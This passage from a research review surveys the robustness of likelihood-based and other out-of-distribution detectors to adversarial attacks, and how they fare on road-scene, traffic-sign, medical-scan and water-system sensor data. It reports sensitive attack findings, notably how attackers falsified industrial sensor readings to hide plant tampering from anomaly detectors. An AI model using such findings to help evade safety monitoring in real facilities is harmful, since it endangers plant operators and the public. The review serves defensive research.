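DISTRO did better under actual ℓ∞ attacks, with an AUROC of 0.832 against ProoD's 0.642. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain may come from weaker attacks, because the denoiser's randomness makes gradients less reliable. When they retrained the methods with a common architecture, the AUROC was 0.717 for DISTRO and 0.646 for ProoD.

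### Defences without a proof

Other defences have only been tested against attacks. They can have much higher AUROCs than the certified methods guarantee, but a better attack may lower those figures.

ALOE, by Chen and colleagues, trains a classifier on perturbed familiar images and perturbed outliers. Their attack used 10 gradient steps to perturb both familiar and OOD images, changing each value by at most 1 grey level. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered AUROC from 0.983 to 0.913 for ALOE and from 0.985 to 0.251 for a classifier trained on unperturbed outliers.

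ALOE did much worse against larger perturbations. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* trained and attacked it with a budget of 8 grey levels, again with 10 steps. ALOE's AUROC was 0.843 on clean images and 0.287 when both in-distribution and OOD images were attacked. The OOD datasets differed from those in the earlier test, so the larger budget may not fully explain the worse result.

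The same paper introduces ATD, which trains a discriminator on features from an adversarially trained classifier. A generator supplies artificial outlier features, and training perturbs both the familiar images and a set of real outliers. The attack on ATD used 100 steps and a budget of 8 grey levels. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.862 when the attack perturbed only the OOD images, and to 0.693 when it perturbed the familiar images too. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the AUROC was 0.553 when the attack perturbed both.

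The paper also reports that the detection AUROC of a defence called OSAD fell from 0.813 to 0.544 when the attack targeted its detector instead of its classifier.

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes ROSS, the most recent of these defences, which works on networks that are already trained. ROSS scores 25 noisy copies of each input with an existing classifier-based detector, takes the median score, and adds a bonus if the median is high and the scores vary little. The idea is that scores are more stable around familiar images.

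The strongest version of ROSS, which uses distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, had an AUROC of 0.866 on clean CIFAR-10 comparisons. Under 40-step attacks with perturbations of 2 grey levels, its AUROC was 0.810 for both into-distribution and false-alarm attacks. At 8 levels, it was 0.588 and 0.591, respectively, compared with 0.179 and 0.355 without ROSS. More noise makes the detector more robust but less accurate on clean data. For a version based on another score, raising the noise from 0.025 to 0.1 lowered the clean AUROC from 0.912 to 0.847.

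These attacks targeted the underlying score instead of ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack at 4 grey levels, but it was weaker than the standard one, leaving the AUROC about 3 percentage points higher, which they attribute to noisy gradients. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the standard attack, so an adaptive attack that does worse probably hasn't found the best perturbations, and ROSS may be less robust than its figures suggest.

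The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The OOD datasets and attacks differ between rows, so small differences in AUROC mean little. The GOOD, ProoD and DISTRO figures come from Franco and colleagues.

| Method | Inputs under attack | Budget, grey levels | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCU, SVHN only | OOD | 2.55 | 0.971 | 0.148 | 0 |
| GOOD | OOD | 2.55 | 0.931 | 0.781 | 0.575 |
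| ProoD | OOD | 2.55 | 0.987 | 0.642 | 0.596 |
| DISTRO | OOD | 2.55 | 0.987 | 0.832 | 0.595 |
| ALOE, original test | both | 1 | 0.983 | 0.913 | – |
| ALOE, later test | both | 8 | 0.843 | 0.287 | – |
| ATD | OOD | 8 | 0.943 | 0.862 | – |
| ATD | both | 8 | 0.943 | 0.693 | – |
| ROSS | OOD | 8 | 0.866 | 0.588 | – |

CCU is the only method in the table that uses an explicit likelihood.

### Smoothing a likelihood

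ROSS reports no certificate, but median smoothing can provide one for any score, including a log-likelihood. Let s̃(x) be the median score over noisy copies of x, and let Q_q(x) be the score that a fraction q of those copies fall below. The standard result is

$$\tilde s(x+\delta) \le Q_q(x), \qquad q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 1 grey level gives a perturbation of length 0.217. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, q is 0.985, so if more than 98.5% of an OOD image's noisy copies score below the threshold, the smoothed detector will reject the image under any change of up to 1 grey level. Checking this reliably takes far more than 25 copies. To cover changes of up to 8 grey levels at the same q, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.8, or about 204 grey levels, which would obscure the image.

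Even the smaller amount of noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would dominate a flow's likelihood. Its entropy is about 6.7 bits per value, nearly twice what Glow uses for a clean CIFAR-10 image. The engineer would therefore have to set the threshold using noisy familiar images. A denoiser like DISTRO's might help, but it could also make OOD images look more familiar.

Smoothing also does not protect against likelihood inversion. A certificate can only guarantee that when the smoothed detector rejects an input, it also rejects nearby perturbed versions, so the certificate does not help if the detector accepts an unperturbed image of a house number.

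## What do tests on camera, medical and industrial sensor data show?

Attacks on benchmark images usually assume the attacker can change every pixel. With sensor data, an attacker may control only some channels, the readings have to agree with one another, and a detector usually receives many readings in a row. Adaptive attacks have defeated detectors of tampered readings in water systems, but those detectors measure reconstruction error rather than likelihood. The camera and medical studies below use flows or other likelihood models, and none tests an attacker who knows about the detector.

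### Road scenes and traffic signs

In *DAAIN* (2021), von Baußnern, Otterbach and colleagues monitored a network that labels each pixel of a street photograph, for example as road or person. Their flow modelled the network's internal activations instead of the photographs. To keep the flow small, they gave it a fixed random sample of up to 1,784 activations, which they kept secret from the attacker.

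The flow's likelihood failed as a detector because it was no lower for unfamiliar or attacked photographs than for ordinary ones. Von Baußnern and colleagues therefore scored the flow's codes in other ways. The most successful score used histograms to measure how rare each value of the code was. The table shows only the best of many configurations, so its results are probably somewhat optimistic.

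| Change to the photograph | AUROC | Ordinary photographs flagged when 95% of changed ones are caught |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial fog | 1.000 | 0.1% |
| Upside-down image | 1.000 | 0.1% |
| Artificial frost | 0.850 | 59% |
| Altered colours | 0.667 | 86% |
| Single-step attack, aiming for "road" | 0.848 | 51% |
| Repeated-step attack, no target | 0.574 | 87% |
| Universal perturbation | 0.568 | 88% |
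| Repeated-step attack, aiming for "person" | 0.517 | 93% |

The detector missed most of the attacks at any tolerable false-alarm rate, even though they were designed to fool only the labelling network. It missed attacks that did real damage, such as the untargeted repeated-step attack, which succeeded on about 73% of pixels. The single-step attack was easier to detect, possibly because it had twice the budget of the repeated-step ones.

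A flow that models pixels did much better on traffic signs. *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows* (Gasimov, 2026) trained Glow on clean images from four datasets and attacked six classifiers. Under the strongest attack, the AUROC of the pixel likelihood ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 for German signs, 0.85 to 0.98 for American signs, and 0.80 to 0.94 for Slovenian signs.

These perturbations were large, changing each value by up to 25 grey levels. Pope and colleagues made Glow's likelihoods fall sharply with much smaller changes, although they targeted the likelihood itself. The attacker in Gasimov's experiments knew the classifier but not the flow. Gasimov acknowledges in the thesis that an adaptive attacker could mislead the classifier while keeping the likelihood high, and leaves testing this to future work. Fetaya and colleagues tested such an attack on CIFAR-10, and it succeeded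 every time.

Gasimov also trained flows on pixels and classifier activations together, and concluded that pixels alone work better. Gasimov's explanation is that a successful attack makes the activations resemble those of a normal sign from another class, so the flow assigns them a high likelihood. Detection got worse when the activations came from deeper layers, which fits this explanation and may partly explain the weak results on road scenes. But the thesis's tables support its conclusion only for German signs, where pixels alone did better in all 18 comparisons. On American and Slovenian signs, the combined version did better in 30 of 36. The combined version was slower, adding 3 to 22 milliseconds per image instead of 0.3.

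Research on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, has treated unfamiliar objects and attacks separately. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier's outputs to detect unfamiliar objects. Its method achieved an average precision of 61.31% on one road benchmark, more than ten times the previous best. *ATLAS* (2026) tests object-recognition models against false laser returns added to real driving sequences. Models that performed better on clean data were less affected by missing points but more easily fooled by injected ones.

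Neither study tests a likelihood-based detector under attack. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes even ordinary OOD detection on lidar as underexplored and notes that an unfamiliar object may appear as only a few points. Such an object might barely change a single likelihood computed for the whole scan.

### Medical scans

In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows* (2025), Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues used a normalizing flow to compute the likelihood of features that a classifier extracts from a scan. They trained the flow on 274 brain MRI scans of adults with glioma, a type of tumour, and tested it on scans with simulated faults and scans from other sources.

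| Unfamiliar scans | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Added noise or motion artefacts | 1.000 |
| Abdomen or lower spine | 1.000 |
| Children with brain tumours | 0.805 |
| Altered brightness curve (gamma) | 0.782 |
| Healthy adults | 0.627 |
| Reduced resolution | 0.616 |
| Tumour patients in sub-Saharan Africa | 0.601 |
| Stroke patients | 0.590 |

The AUROC over all the unfamiliar scans was 0.846. If the detector were set to catch 95% of them, it would also flag 68% of familiar scans.

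As on CIFAR-10, noise was easy to detect and loss of detail was hard to detect. The score of 0.616 for reduced resolution is poor but above chance, whereas blurred CIFAR-10 images usually ranked above clean ones. Modelling features instead of pixels may have helped, though the data and models differ too much to be sure.

*Generative AI for Medical Imaging* (2023) found no inversion either. Its method compressed scans into short codes and used a transformer to calculate their likelihood. A model trained on brain tumour scans separated them perfectly from eight other sets of scans, mostly of other organs. The test was probably easy, since a CT scan of a liver looks very different from an MRI scan of a brain.

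Neither medical study tests an adversarial attack. A perfect score on random noise is weak evidence that a detector can catch optimised perturbations, as the earlier Gaussian example showed. An attacker could also try to match the features of a normal scan, much as Liang and colleagues matched a chest X-ray to the final features of ordinary photographs. Lotfi and colleagues use features from all five stages of their network, so an attacker would have to match more features.

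### Tampered readings in water systems

The most complete attack study on sensor data is *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019). The detector is an autoencoder trained on normal readings, such as tank levels, pressures and pump states, that raises an alarm when its average reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Erba and colleagues tested it on a simulated water network with 43 sensors and on WADI, a real test facility, using 82 sensors.

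In these experiments, someone has already interfered with the plant, for example by switching a pump. The attacker then falsifies readings to hide the anomaly, which makes this an into-distribution attack. The table gives recall, the share of anomalous time steps that the detector flags, at a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

| Attacker | Simulated network | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
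| Replays old readings on every sensor | 0 | 0.07 |
| Knows the detector, controls every sensor | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Doesn't know the detector, controls every sensor | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Knows the detector, controls four sensors | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Knows the detector, controls the sensors on one controller | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Replays old readings on one controller's sensors | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Altering the readings of four sensors was enough to hide most of the anomalies at WADI, but Erba and colleagues chose the four that best suited each attack. The result for one controller is more realistic, because an intruder may well gain access to a single device and everything connected to it.

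An attacker who didn't know the detector and had only 5% of the normal data from the simulated network could still cut recall to 0.22. The same attack worked against two other kinds of network, reducing recall from 0.63 to 0.12 and from 0.67 to 0.18. In a live trial at WADI, the detector caught four of five unconcealed manipulations and none of the concealed ones.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) reports a similar result from earlier work on SWaT, a water-treatment facility, where attackers hid real manipulations by changing an average of 2.87 of the 12 monitored sensors.

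These results apply more directly to VAEs than to flows, because an attack that lowers the reconstruction error tends to improve one part of the ELBO. Flows have no reconstruction error, and Erba and colleagues didn't test any.

### Partial control and physical relations

Controlling more sensors doesn't always help the attacker. When the attacker replayed old readings on 25 of the 43 simulated sensors, the detector's recall rose from 0.60 to 0.94, because the old readings contradicted the current ones from the other sensors. For example, a constant tank level is more suspicious than the original anomaly when an untampered flow meter shows water flowing in.

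A likelihood captures relations between sensors through correlations. Suppose two flow meters on the same pipe have readings with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.98, and both are at their average. Raising one reading by 1 lowers the Gaussian log-likelihood by 12.6 nats, but raising both by 1 lowers it by only 0.5 nats because the readings still match. An attacker who controls both meters can therefore report a false flow almost unnoticed, unless a third sensor's reading is inconsistent with theirs.

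*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a hydraulic test rig with 17 channels. The main detector checks the eight combinations of features that vary least in normal operation. It flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel, with a false-alarm rate of 3.18%.

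They then considered attackers who control one to four channels and want to change a prediction about the condition of a component, such as the cooler. In 64.7% of cases, a very small change could shift the prediction while leaving the detector's output essentially the same. When the detector checked at most four combinations, the share was at least 98.9%, because most of these attackers could adjust six or eight numbers, more than the number of combinations checked. When it checked all 85 features, the share was zero.

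A blind spot for tiny changes doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Chebolu and colleagues also ran full attacks on one or two channels, with knowledge of both the detector and the prediction model. Depending on how they split the data, these attacks made a faulty component look healthier than it was in 12% to 17% of cases, but about half of all attempts set off the alarm. Two neural-network detectors had no exact blind spots, yet 24 to 39 of 128 combinations of channels and predictions were still vulnerable to attack.

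Physical relations can help only where enough sensors measure them. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) found that the relations it could extract from WADI's data covered only 3 of 14 recorded attacks. Some water consumption had no meter, so inflow and outflow couldn't be balanced. In a network that counts pedestrians, *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) found that physical constraints always limited the attacker, but less so as the attacker's share of devices rose from 1.7% to 34.5%.

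Because the attacker controls only some sensors, the perturbation budget here limits the number of compromised sensors rather than the size of each change. Each compromised reading can take any value within its normal range, so a certified radius that covers only small changes would not cover such an attack.

### Noise and evidence over time

Sensor noise widens the range of normal scores, so the operator must lower the threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate. Suppose the log-likelihoods of normal camera frames average −7,000 nats, those of unfamiliar frames average −7,100, and both are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 100. A threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate is then about −7,164 and catches 26% of unfamiliar frames. If noise doubles both standard deviations, the threshold drops to −7,329 and catches only 13%. A frame that scores −7,300 would need to gain 136 nats to pass the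 first threshold but passes the second without any perturbation.

Averaging the scores of successive frames narrows the range again. For n independent frames, the standard deviation of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With the original noise level and 25 frames, it falls from 100 to 20. The operator can then raise the threshold to −7,033 without changing the false-alarm rate, and the detector catches more than 99.9% of unfamiliar sequences.

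Averaging removes random variation but not a shift shared by every frame. If an attacker raises the score of each unfamiliar frame by 100 nats, the average matches that of normal frames, and the detector catches only 5% of sequences however many frames it uses. But averaging also means the attacker must be more precise. A gain of 80 nats per frame leaves a gap of 20, and the detector catches 26% of sequences with 25 frames and 64% with 100.

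Averaging scores over several frames makes false-alarm attacks easier. Lowering every normal frame's score by 50 nats raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 13% for single frames, but to 80% for averages of 25. Averaged scores for normal frames fall in a narrower range, which helps the detector catch unfamiliar sequences but also makes it flag normal sequences whose scores an attacker has shifted slightly.

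Successive frames show much the same scene, so real frames are rarely independent. If every pair of scores in the example had a correlation of 0.5, averaging 25 frames would reduce the standard deviation only to 72, and the detector would catch 40% of unfamiliar sequences. More frames would hardly help, because the standard deviation could not fall below 71.

In the water-system tests, Erba and colleagues' detector averaged its errors over 60 seconds on the WADI recordings and over five minutes in the live trial, but the attacks still worked. The detector compared the average with the same threshold it would use for a single reading, so an attacker who kept every error below that threshold also kept the average below it. A lower threshold, set from averaged normal data, would have required the attacker to keep the average error smaller.

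Detectors that follow measurements over time can still expose an imperfect attack. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) tested two such detectors in a simulated plant. Both caught the covert attack and raised no false alarms in attack-free runs. CUSUM, which accumulates small deviations, took much longer than the other and only narrowly crossed its threshold.

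### Which benchmark findings carry over

Even without an attacker, likelihood has failed on unfamiliar inputs in road scenes, where the flow modelled activations. Neither medical study showed an inversion, but the weakness on images that have lost detail also appeared in brain scans, in a milder form.

The traffic-sign results support the finding that perturbing familiar images sharply lowers a flow's likelihood. They don't confirm that changes of a few grey levels are enough, because the attacks targeted the classifier and could make changes of up to about 25 levels.

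Adaptive attacks have made anomalous water-system data look normal, including at a real facility, but the detectors they fooled used reconstruction error rather than likelihood. None of the sensor studies described here repeats the attacks that raised the likelihood of unfamiliar benchmark images, tests a corrected likelihood score against an adaptive attacker, or certifies the robustness of a likelihood-based detector.
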